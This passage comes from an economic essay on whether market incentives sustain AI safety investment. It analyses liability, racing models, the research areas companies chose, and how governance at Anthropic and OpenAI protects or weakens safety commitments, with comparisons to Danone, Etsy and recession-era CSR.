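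Unlike the other channels, recruitment can reward safety without an accident happening first. Employees can see whether their company tests its models properly, and they can leave if it stops. Delaney and colleagues expected companies with a good reputation for safety to attract better researchers. They suggested that impressive work on interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside a model, would help with hiring even though most customers would never hear of it.

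How much safety investment helps a developer recruit and keep staff depends on how many skilled people care about safety and how hard they are to replace. If equally good candidates are indifferent to safety, the developer loses little when staff who care about it leave. Even staff who care may stay if leaving means giving up valuable shares. A developer may also find that publishing safety research satisfies recruits at much lower cost than delaying a product.

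### Harms larger than the company

Liability can make a developer pay for harm to strangers, whereas customers rarely do. But victims first have to show who caused the harm. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that it was unclear who would be liable when an autonomous system injured members of the public. Delaney and colleagues point out that the cause is even harder to trace when a failure results from the interaction of AI systems from several developers.

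The threat of lawsuits gives a developer a reason to fix the dangers it knows about, but it can also discourage safety research that might reveal others. For example, some researchers build small deceptive models to learn whether safety training would remove the deception. Delaney and colleagues warn that a company with such results may be more likely to lose a negligence case later, because the results show that it knew of the danger.

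The size of the harm affects whether safety pays, even when every harm can be traced to its source. A profit-maximising developer would adopt a hypothetical safeguard that costs \$100 million if it saved \$150 million in expected claims from ordinary accidents.

Now suppose that the safeguard does nothing about ordinary accidents but lowers the chance of a \$10 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. To society it is worth

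$$0.0001 \times \$10\text{ trillion} = \$1\text{ billion}.$$

A developer worth \$500 billion can lose at most \$500 billion, however much harm it does. To its owners the safeguard is worth only

$$0.0001 \times \$500\text{ billion} = \$50\text{ million}.$$

They turn it down, although society would have gained ten dollars for every dollar spent.

Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell concluded that such defendants take too little care and engage in too many risky activities. Higher damages do not solve the problem when a developer already stands to lose everything. A wealthier developer has more at stake, and in the example, a company worth \$1 trillion would break even on the safeguard. The cap on what a developer can lose also distorts its priorities, since accidents that do \$1 trillion and \$10 trillion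 of harm cost the \$500 billion developer the same.

A little altruism would change the decision. The safeguard costs \$50 million more than it saves the owners, but it spares outsiders about \$1 billion of expected harm. Managers would therefore adopt it if they gave outsiders' losses about five percent of the weight they give their own ($\delta \approx 0.05$). When the potential harm is very large, a small altruistic motive can matter more than the business case.

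Insurance can help with timing, because it turns a possible loss years from now into a premium due this year. If an insurer can check a developer's safeguards and charge less for good ones, the developer saves money immediately. If the insurer can't check them, coverage may make the developer less careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm. Shavell also noted that defendants who can't pay for the harm they cause have less reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses they would otherwise escape. A law could require developers to buy insurance, but the policy would have a limit, and a \$10 trillion harm is far beyond what any insurer could pay.

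### One provider, many business customers

Businesses that build products on an AI model have more reason than the public to ask about its safety, because their customers will blame them when it fails. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined. The provider loses nothing directly, but it still has a reason to make the model safer, because the agencies will pay more for one that causes them fewer accidents.

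The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add training with its own data before the agencies compete for travellers. Accidents become less frequent as training data grows, but each extra batch helps less than the one before.

An agency weighs the cost of data against the accidents that the data prevents. Let $A$ be the profit it loses when its cost per sale rises by one dollar, $\lambda$ the price of a unit of data, and $z$ the accident cost per sale with a single unit. In the simple case where doubling the data halves the accident cost, an agency that does all its own training chooses the amount $k$ that minimises $Az/k + \lambda k$, which is

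$$k = \sqrt{\frac{zA}{\lambda}}.$$

Competition makes $A$ larger for a single agency than for the industry. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. All the agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. Rival shops may overspend on advertising for a similar reason.

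With $m$ agencies, the value of lower costs to one agency exceeds their value to the industry by a factor of

$$\frac{2+\eta(m-2)}{2-\eta},$$

where $\eta$ measures, as in the pollution model, how far one firm's price falls when a rival sells an extra unit. The table works this out for $\eta = 0.5$, in the case where the agencies do their own training.

| Competing agencies | Each agency's safety level, compared with the one that maximises industry profit | Each agency's safety level, compared with a market of two |
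|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 times | 100% |
| 5 | 1.53 times | 83% |
| 10 | 2.00 times | 67% |

Ten agencies exceed the industry's preferred level by much more than two do, yet each of the ten is less safe than each of the two. An agency's training costs the same however many trips it sells. With more rivals, each agency sells fewer trips, so the same training saves it less money.

This can reverse once there are many competing agencies. The provider's training makes the model safer for all of them, so that training earns more fees as the number of agencies grows. Eventually the provider does so much safety training that the agencies stop adding their own, and after that, adding more agencies raises total safety.

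The provider may still invest too little, because it pays the full cost of its training but bargaining gives the agencies part of the benefit. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription, the two sides have equal bargaining power, and the provider's data suits the agencies' needs moderately well ($\rho = 0.5$ in Tsoy's notation). As long as the agencies also do some training, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The agencies make up the difference, so their chatbots are just as safe, but each agency pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. If the agencies have stopped training, nobody makes up any shortfall.

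Tsoy also finds that safety stays the same however the law divides an existing liability between the provider and the agencies, because a provider that has to pay part of the damages charges a higher fee. A new liability raises safety if training can prevent the accidents it covers. Otherwise, it mainly makes the product less profitable, which can reduce spending on safety.

Developers can spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit and still spend too little for the public, because industry profit leaves out any harm to travellers that the agencies don't have to pay for. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, that become predictably rarer with more training. The results support the view that competition can sustain the kinds of safety business customers want, but they are not evidence that a travel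 agency would pay extra for a model that refuses to help someone else make a pathogen.

### Heading off regulation

A developer may also invest in safety to prevent a strict new law or to be ready for one. Delaney and colleagues expected this motive to encourage work on safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities. Governments were beginning to require such tests, and a company that designs its own can influence what regulators ask for. It may then prefer tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. The same motive can discourage research on interpretability, which might speed up regulation that depends on explaining how a model reached a decision. A company that dislikes such rules may not want to make them practical.

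New laws usually apply to the whole industry, so one developer's accident can lead to regulation that imposes costs on all its rivals. If a strict law would cost three developers the same amount, one whose caution prevents it gets only a third of the benefit. The other two get the rest whether or not they were careful. A purely strategic developer may therefore do too little to prevent regulation, even when all three would be better off without it.

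### Why a race can defeat the business case

Safety practices that take time also put a developer at a disadvantage if being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues describe responsible development as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them be careful but each has a reason to hurry. In the illustrative payoffs below, each number is one developer's profit, which depends on its own choice and its rival's.

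| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 10 | 3 |
| **Developer rushes** | 13 | 6 |

Rushing earns the developer 3 more than being careful, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both rush and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both were careful.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table. Companies cooperate more readily when they gain more from all being careful (raising the 10), lose less by being careful alone (raising the 3), gain less by rushing alone (lowering the 13), and do worse when everyone rushes (lowering the 6). The fifth condition is trust that the others will be careful.

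With the payoffs in the table, a developer does better by rushing even if it is certain that its rival will be careful, so trust makes no difference. If the payoff for rushing alone were 9 instead of 13, a developer would choose to be careful when it was at least 75 percent confident that its rival would be too. If the payoff for being careful alone were also 5 instead of 3, 50 percent confidence would be enough. Promises and inspections between rivals therefore become useful only when the payoff for rushing alone is low enough.

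The argument also assumes that being first brings an advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, since companies that enter later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They present their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios. They also assume, as a worst case, that companies are driven only by profit, but they call this assumption implausible and warn that it can become self-fulfilling.

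### More competitors, less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which presents an early model of the AI race, found that adding teams or increasing hostility between them could raise the danger of a disaster. Surprisingly, better information also increased the risk.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed.

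When enough firms compete, each keeps racing even though it expects to lose from the arrival of AGI. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the winner gains \$1 trillion if all goes well, that there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe, and that the catastrophe would destroy every developer, each worth \$500 billion. With five equal developers, each expects to gain \$160 billion from the prize and lose \$100 billion from the catastrophe. With ten, each expects to gain only \$80 billion and lose the same \$100 billion. A developer that dropped out would still expect to lose \$100 billion, because the other nine would carry on, and it would give up its chance of the prize, so it is better off racing.

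Eight developers would break even in this example, which treats the chance of catastrophe as fixed. In the full model, the firms' choices determine that chance. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, extra resources may improve safety in markets with few firms because each firm can then invest more in both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make a market with few firms more dangerous.

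The model also implies that AI executives who warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation may have strategic motives, even if they sound altruistic. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that a firm may support industry-wide rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A purely strategic developer could sincerely want a law that slows it down if the law also slows its rivals.

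### How far selfish developers would slow down together

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of the collective action problem in an illustrative scenario. Three developers are moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule sets the share of computing power that all three put into making models more capable, so as to maximise their combined payoff, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 percent. The rule gives no weight to harm outside the three companies, so even developers with no concern for the public would want to move much more slowly if they could all be held to the same pace.

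Developers do not slow down on their own for two reasons. Each bears only a third of the total loss when it adds to the risk, and each is more likely to win the commercial prize if it arrives sooner. Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, which for small risks is roughly the chance of catastrophe. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower this hazard by 0.083. A developer with no prize to win, which counted only a third of the hazard and discounted the future by 0.25 percent a month, would accept the delay for a reduction as small as 0.0075, so it would slow down. The contest for the prize therefore explains most of the hurry in this scenario.

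That conclusion depends heavily on how Gan set up the calculation. He assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capabilities research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. This shows how strong the contest must be if the rest of the scenario is right, but it does not measure its strength in real companies. The 75 percent figure comes from another group's worked example. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule falls from 65 percent to 44 percent (both figures average over the order in which he removes the two forces).

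In this model, spending more on safety reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than slowing down does. If every developer raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model the race continues.

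The models differ on what a single careful developer can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that if one company credibly commits to developing AI more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's scenario, rivals slow down only partly, and they could speed up instead if the prize worked differently. A developer deciding whether to pause would need to know which model fits its market.

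*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that develop AI while knowledge of how to make it safe advances separately. If both start at the most advanced level that is still safe, then under some conditions racing forever and keeping pace with safety are both stable outcomes, and both firms prefer to keep pace. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms make keeping pace more likely. A leader that is already far beyond the safe level keeps racing, but one that is only slightly beyond it pauses and lets its rival catch up. Safety research can therefore reduce risk indirectly, by making it worthwhile for a leading firm to wait.

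### What companies chose to study

If the business case shapes what developers do, we would expect them to do more safety research in areas that also bring commercial benefits. To see which areas developers studied, Delaney and colleagues collected papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a public archive of research papers, and included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked at one of the companies. They then read the titles and abstracts of the 80 papers and assigned each to the area that fitted it best.

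They then judged how each area might affect a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation and the usefulness of its products. The table shows the number of papers in each area and the main incentives they identified.

| Research area | Papers | Main commercial reasons for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Training models on human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
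| Interpretability | 19 | Helps with hiring and may lead to better models, but few customers notice |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Allows companies to sell AI for higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators and supports claims of safety |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Restrictions could make AI agents less valuable |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes products more reliable |
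| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | Distant and uncertain benefits |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and safety cases |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Could cause alarm, invite regulation and add to legal risk |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Useful as AI agents spread, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Allows wider use, but has little publicity value |

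The four largest areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and all four have some commercial use. The clearest case is training on human feedback, which researchers first developed for safety and which also made chatbots much better at doing what users asked. Delaney and colleagues expected slow progress on deliberately misaligned test models, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design unless governments, philanthropists or universities funded the work.

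An area's commercial value is far from a perfect guide to how many papers companies published on it. Only three papers were about honesty, despite its obvious commercial value, while nineteen were about interpretability, which had weaker commercial support. Anthropic published most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that its values and history might explain this better than commercial incentives. They otherwise left companies' values out of their analysis, because they could not tell how values would affect which research areas companies chose and thought that companies might become more profit-driven as the stakes rose.

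The number of papers is also an imperfect guide to effort. A company may keep research on honesty secret because it would help competitors, or research on robustness because it would help attackers. The published record could therefore understate the work most in the areas with the strongest business case.

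## What could make an altruistic commitment last

When a safeguard no longer earns back its cost, a developer keeps it only if the people in charge want it for other reasons, can afford it and stay in charge. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that the companies training the most capable models would not meet these conditions for long. They expected these companies to abandon their frontier safety frameworks, the published rules for testing such models and for acting when they reach set levels of danger. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes their prediction that these policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

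### Why only profit-maximisers might stay at the frontier

Hermle and Leicht start from the premise that no developer can pay to train frontier models with its own money, so each depends on investors and on the companies that supply computing power. Their second premise is that these backers want a return. A listed company such as Microsoft would struggle to justify spending billions of dollars on a model that the developer might refuse to release out of concern for strangers. The third premise is that if one developer keeps its costly commitments, backers can fund a less scrupulous rival, and the careful developer is then no longer among the leaders.

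Hermle and Leicht conclude that even a developer founded for the sake of safety, and run by people who sincerely care about it, has to behave as if it cared only about profit. They make an exception for technical safety research, which often improves the product.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues, most of the staff threatened to follow him there, and within five days Altman had his job back.

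The first premise is hard to dispute. Anthropic raised \$81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and technology companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another \$26 billion of shares privately (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at \$111.50, breaching \$2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). It already held \$131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic had spent very little of the money it had raised until then. Together, these funds would cover the \$69.8 billion of bills due within twelve months more than three times over, so no backer could force the company to drop a safeguard next year by withholding money.

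But Anthropic has promised suppliers about \$895 billion, almost four times its cash, and nearly all of it is for computing. Hart and Zingales (2017) remark in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that a founder who wants future managers to pursue profit can load the company with debt. Long computing contracts have much the same effect. If a pause froze Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter level, about \$68 billion a year, contract payments due in the next twelve months would use up all of it, leaving nothing for salaries. Its savings would cover a pause of a year or two, but probably not a much longer one.

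The second premise is weaker, because investors can earn a fair return without insisting on maximum profit. Suppose a company is worth \$100 a share if it keeps a costly safeguard and \$150 if it drops it. An investor who pays \$100 and expects the safeguard to stay does as well as one who pays \$150 for the same company without it. The founders bear the cost, since they raise less money for each share they sell. After the sale, however, the investor who paid \$100 has an incentive to get the safeguard dropped, because that would make him \$50 a share.

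Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports. Investors still paid \$83 a share, above the range the company had first set. They may share its aims, or they may expect its public purpose to cost them little, and the price is consistent with either explanation.

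As for the third premise, Shleifer's account suggests that high margins would let a developer keep its commitments, but Anthropic does not yet have high margins. It made an operating profit of \$974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of \$567 million in the third. Any freedom it has to keep its commitments comes from its cash and its founders' votes.

Employees who care about safety and are hard to replace might also protect a commitment, because they could leave if the developer dropped it. OpenAI's employees had this kind of power in 2023 and used it to bring back the executive whom the non-profit's board had dismissed. When Anthropic listed its shares, employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading, which makes it easier to resign on principle. But the shares they still own now have a daily market price, which may make them less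 willing to put safety ahead of profit.

Gallagher argues that events in 2026 bore out the prediction, mainly citing Anthropic, which in February withdrew its commitment to pause. But the explanations she quotes concern rivals, not investors. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them would have forced a slowdown while competitors kept building. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that competitors were "blazing ahead". So Hermle and Leicht were right about the outcome, but their explanation, that backers would demand it, remains unproven. Founders can arrange a company's shares so that investors have no say in safety decisions, but this won't slow down rivals.

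### How a takeover turns a firm to profit

Hart and Zingales accept Friedman's view that managers work for the owners, but they deny that owners want only money. Shareholders also buy electric cars and free-range chicken, and they may want their companies to act on the same concerns. Friedman thought companies should earn as much as possible and leave shareholders to give the proceeds away. Hart and Zingales agree about charitable gifts, which anyone can make, but disagree when only the company can prevent a harm cheaply. A shareholder worried about mass shootings may achieve more if Walmart stops selling high-capacity magazines than if she donates her dividend to gun control. Likewise, a shareholder in an AI developer could not use her dividend to recall a dangerous model.

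Suppose the company is worth \$100 a share with its safeguard and \$150 without it, and the safeguard spares outsiders \$60 of harm per share. In the notation above, a shareholder votes to keep the safeguard if $\delta \times 60$ exceeds the \$50 she gives up, so she needs a $\delta$ above 5/6. If every shareholder had a $\delta$ of 0.9, they would vote unanimously to keep it.

Now a bidder who cares only about money offers \$120 for each share, whether or not his bid succeeds. He announces that if he gets more than half the shares, he will drop the safeguard and force out the remaining holders at \$110. One small shareholder faces these outcomes:

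| | Bid fails | Bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **She sells** | \$120, and she can buy back in at \$100 | \$120 |
| **She holds** | \$100 | \$110 |

The shareholder makes more money by selling in both columns. Her concern for outsiders does not change this, because her few shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she feels little responsibility for it. Every shareholder reasons this way, and the bidder gets shares worth \$150 for about \$120 each. Together, the shareholders and the bidder gain \$50 a share, while outsiders lose \$60 and the company loses a safeguard that every owner would have voted for.

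Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". It runs in one direction because an altruist who bought the profitable company at \$150 and restored the safeguard would own something worth \$100, and she would rather somebody else took the loss. According to ProMarket's account of the paper, whether shareholders sell also depends on their moral philosophy. Those who judge acts purely by their consequences will sell, because one sale changes nothing, but a shareholder who followed Kant's rule, to act only as she could want everyone to act, would refuse.

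American law has made such bids much harder. Delaware courts now make it difficult to force out the remaining shareholders at a lower price, which removes the penalty for refusing to sell. Many companies have also adopted "poison pills", which in effect oblige a bidder to win a shareholder vote, and the altruists in the example would win that vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift persists anyway, because many directors believe, wrongly in their view, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

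In Hart and Zingales's model, competition can make shareholders more willing to vote for a safeguard, because it reduces the profit they give up by doing so. Suppose a firm can sell ten units, each costing \$8 to make without the safeguard and \$10 with it, and that operating without it does a fixed \$25 of harm. At a price of \$12, the safeguard costs shareholders \$20, so they vote for it only if $\delta$, the weight they put on the harm, is above 0.8. If rivals push the price down to \$9, the firm earns only \$10 without the safeguard, and a $\delta$ above 0.4 is enough. But at \$9 the firm can't cover its costs with the safeguard, so voting for it means closing the firm. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that managers and workers who want the firm to survive might persuade shareholders to vote against it.

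### Who holds power at Anthropic

Hart and Zingales list several defences for a founder who wants a company to keep its principles after she sells it. She can keep special voting shares, stagger the directors' terms, write a mission into the charter, or entrench a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors. Anthropic uses some version of all four.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors. In 2023, Anthropic described the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the five kinds of share in the prospectus.

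| Share class | Who holds it | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
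| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of protected matters | No |

General votes include the election of the other three directors, so a bidder who bought every Class A share still could not elect anyone to the board against the founders' wishes. In the takeover example, the bidder would have paid \$120 for shares in a company that kept its safeguard and was still worth \$100. The prospectus says the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report.

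The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, or block the release of a model. According to the prospectus, it has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous, they would have to find directors who agreed and would overrule or replace the executives. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board, so the trust could do this, but only slowly.

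The trust also doesn't fully control its own powers. Under its original terms, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change them without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Anthropic says that sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Hart and Zingales consider this arrangement reliable in charitable foundations but costly in businesses, where it can also protect incompetent managers.

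According to the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders holds between 241 and 246 million Class A shares, worth about \$20 billion at the offer price. A safety decision that lowered the share price by one percent would cost each of them about \$200 million. But together they own only about an eighth of the company, so when they give up a dollar of its value to benefit strangers, other shareholders pay about 87 cents of it. Friedman would have objected to this use of other shareholders' money, although these shareholders knew the terms when they bought.

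The founders' control can fail in two ways. If a majority of them cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, so the public decides. Their control also ends if too few of them remain. After 90 consecutive days with fewer than three founders in the group, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company redeems the founders' and employees' special shares for nothing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that directors then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any attempt to take over the board. The trust would still choose a majority of the directors.

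Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its purpose against profit. If the company is unlisted, they must hold at least 2 percent of its shares, which at Anthropic's offer price would be about \$22 billion. Now that Anthropic is listed, \$2 million of shares is enough. Hart and Zingales doubt that such suits will achieve much, because courts already defer to directors' business judgement and a mission is harder to measure than profit. People injured by a dangerous model can't bring this kind of suit unless they also own shares.

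### OpenAI's foundation and its committee

In October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, turned the business into a public benefit corporation and kept about 26 percent of it, while Microsoft held about 27 percent. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. A safety and security committee of the foundation's board can require changes to a model or halt its release, whereas Anthropic's trust cannot act on a product directly.

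Delaware's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring plan and secured further terms before agreeing not to oppose it. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not on the company's. Because the foundation is a charity, the attorney general can also sue it if it neglects its mission, without needing to own shares.

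In practice, the foundation and the company were barely separate at first. When the reorganisation took effect, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so dismissing the company's directors would have required the foundation's board members to dismiss themselves. Most of the foundation's wealth also consists of OpenAI shares, so halting an important release would reduce the money it has for grants. A stock listing would not by itself remove the foundation's right to appoint directors, which does not depend on how much of the company it owns, but it would show the foundation every day how its caution affected the value of its shares.

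In 2023, OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Altman but no way to keep the staff from leaving with him. The same weakness could limit formal powers of this kind at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Danone and Etsy

Two companies outside AI put a social purpose to the test of the stock market without founders' shares or a trust to protect it.

Danone, the French food company, wrote social and environmental goals into its articles of association in June 2020 under a new legal status for companies with a mission. Shareholders approved the change with more than 99 percent of the votes cast, and Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive, told them they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman. Within months, two investment funds, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, were campaigning for new leadership, complaining that Danone's returns lagged behind those of rivals such as Nestlé.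 The board removed Faber in March 2021.

The two funds did not need to buy Danone to force out its chief executive. Both were minority shareholders, and the directors gave way without a vote of the shareholders, who had approved the mission nine months before. Danone kept its legal status as a mission-driven company and continued to report against its goals. The case is weaker evidence for amoral drift than it may seem, because Danone's results had been poor and investors had ordinary reasons to want a change. It does show that a mission in a company's articles will not protect the executive who champions it.

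Etsy, an American marketplace for handmade goods, was a certified B Corp but had no legally binding mission. B Lab, the non-profit that certifies companies as B Corps if they meet its social and environmental standards, required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to stay certified. Etsy listed its shares in 2015. In May 2017, under pressure from an activist investor with a small stake, it replaced its chief executive, and it went on to cut about a fifth of its staff. Later that year it decided against becoming a public benefit corporation and let its certification lapse.

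Etsy still pursued some of the certificate's aims after losing it. In 2019, under the same new chief executive, it began offsetting the carbon emissions from all its deliveries, which was cheap and likely to appeal to its customers.

Danone and Etsy had ordinary shareholders who could threaten to replace the board. Anthropic's share classes and OpenAI's foundation remove that threat. Danone and Etsy are therefore examples of what can happen without such defences, but they aren't evidence of whether the defences work.

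### When the profit reason goes, and when the people go

Altruism may be the more durable motive because concern for outsiders can sustain a practice that is no longer profitable. This concern matters most for catastrophes that would cost far more than a developer could pay. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

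However, concern for people does not commit a developer to any particular safeguard. Hart and Zingales illustrate the problem with two firms that sell the same product. If the ethical firm accepts higher costs, it may lose the whole market to a rival that does more damage. Hart and Zingales leave open whether the ethical firm may then do some harm itself to prevent worse. A developer that believes its rivals are reckless can use the same reasoning to persuade itself not to pause, while still caring about the public. Kaplan's remark about competitors is as consistent with this reasoning as with the profit motive.

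On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety, and not to bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow frontier AI development only together with the rest of the industry. The two positions are compatible as long as no rival is about to overtake Anthropic. If one were, outsiders would have no way to hold Amodei to his promise.

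The main argument against relying on altruism is that no outsider enforces it, and the defences against takeover strengthen that argument. Votes that stop a bidder from weakening a safeguard also stop shareholders from strengthening it. The structure protects the founders' judgement, even if that judgement changes. If the founders came to care less about outsiders, or persuaded themselves that moving faster was safer, the trust could appoint different directors, but on Mowshowitz's reading they and the employees could overrule the trust.

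An altruistic motive seems more likely to survive a fall in profits, while a strategic one seems more likely to survive a change of leadership. A new chief executive still has the business reasons for keeping a safeguard, but he may not share his predecessor's concern for strangers. Etsy lost its B Corp certification about seven months after the departure of the executive who had valued it.

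## Evidence from other competitive industries

Danone and Etsy are only two companies, and investors had ordinary complaints about the financial results of both. Other researchers have followed hundreds of firms at a time through a recession, tariff cuts and changes in competition law. They could usually observe the firms' actions but not their motives.

### What firms cut in the 2008–2009 recession

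The recession of 2008–2009 is the closest thing to a direct test of which responsible practices last. In *Managing Responsibly in Tough Economic Times*, Bansal, Jiang and Jung (2015) used data from 2003 to 2009 to examine which ones 1,666 American companies kept when money ran short. They divided the practices into "strategic" and "tactical" and expected the strategic ones to last longer.

Bansal and colleagues classify practices as strategic or tactical regardless of the motive behind them. A strategic practice takes a lot of time and money to build and changes how the firm works, such as redesigning a supply chain to cut pollution or rewriting employment rules to protect workers' rights. A tactical practice is small and easy to stop, such as a one-off gift to a hospital or a food charity. Bansal and colleagues expected a strategic practice to survive because it becomes part of the staff's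 daily routine.

According to strategy+business' *The Subtleties of CSR in Hard Times*, which summarises the study, large firms on average cut back on CSR during the recession. Those with comparatively strong finances tended to keep their strategic practices, and some expanded them. The comparison allowed for differences in firms' size and debt. This pattern fits Shleifer's account, in which owners spend less on ethical conduct as they become poorer.

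The labels "strategic" and "tactical" describe practices rather than motives, so this doesn't show that profit outlasts altruism. A company's gift to charity in December counts as tactical even if the company's motive is strategic, such as getting into the newspapers. If a founder reorganises her factory because she can't bear to see workers hurt, the reorganisation counts as strategic, although her motive is altruistic. Some practices are also hard to classify. Intel pledged \$100 million to education programmes around the world as its profits collapsed in late 2008. A pledge of money looks tactical, but a long programme that teaches children to use computers could also create customers for a chip maker.

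The cost of stopping could explain why strategic practices last longer, even if every firm cared only about profit. Suppose a supply-chain programme and a yearly donation each cost \$10 million a year and bring in \$7 million, during a recession that managers expect to last two years. Cancelling either one would save \$6 million over the two years. The firm cancels the donation, which costs nothing to stop, but keeps the supply-chain programme if unwinding it would cost \$20 million in new contracts and retraining. Both practices have the same motive and returns, so the difference comes from the cost of stopping. An AI developer that has written the weapons filter into its software and customer contracts may keep it for a similar reason, whatever led it to build the filter.

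Flammer and Ioannou (2021) studied the same crisis with a design that comes closer to an experiment. Borrowing became very expensive in 2007, which hurt companies whose long-term debt fell due soon afterwards. The companies had taken out those loans years earlier, so the timing was largely luck. Flammer and Ioannou found that these companies cut staff and spent less on buildings and equipment, but maintained their research and CSR.

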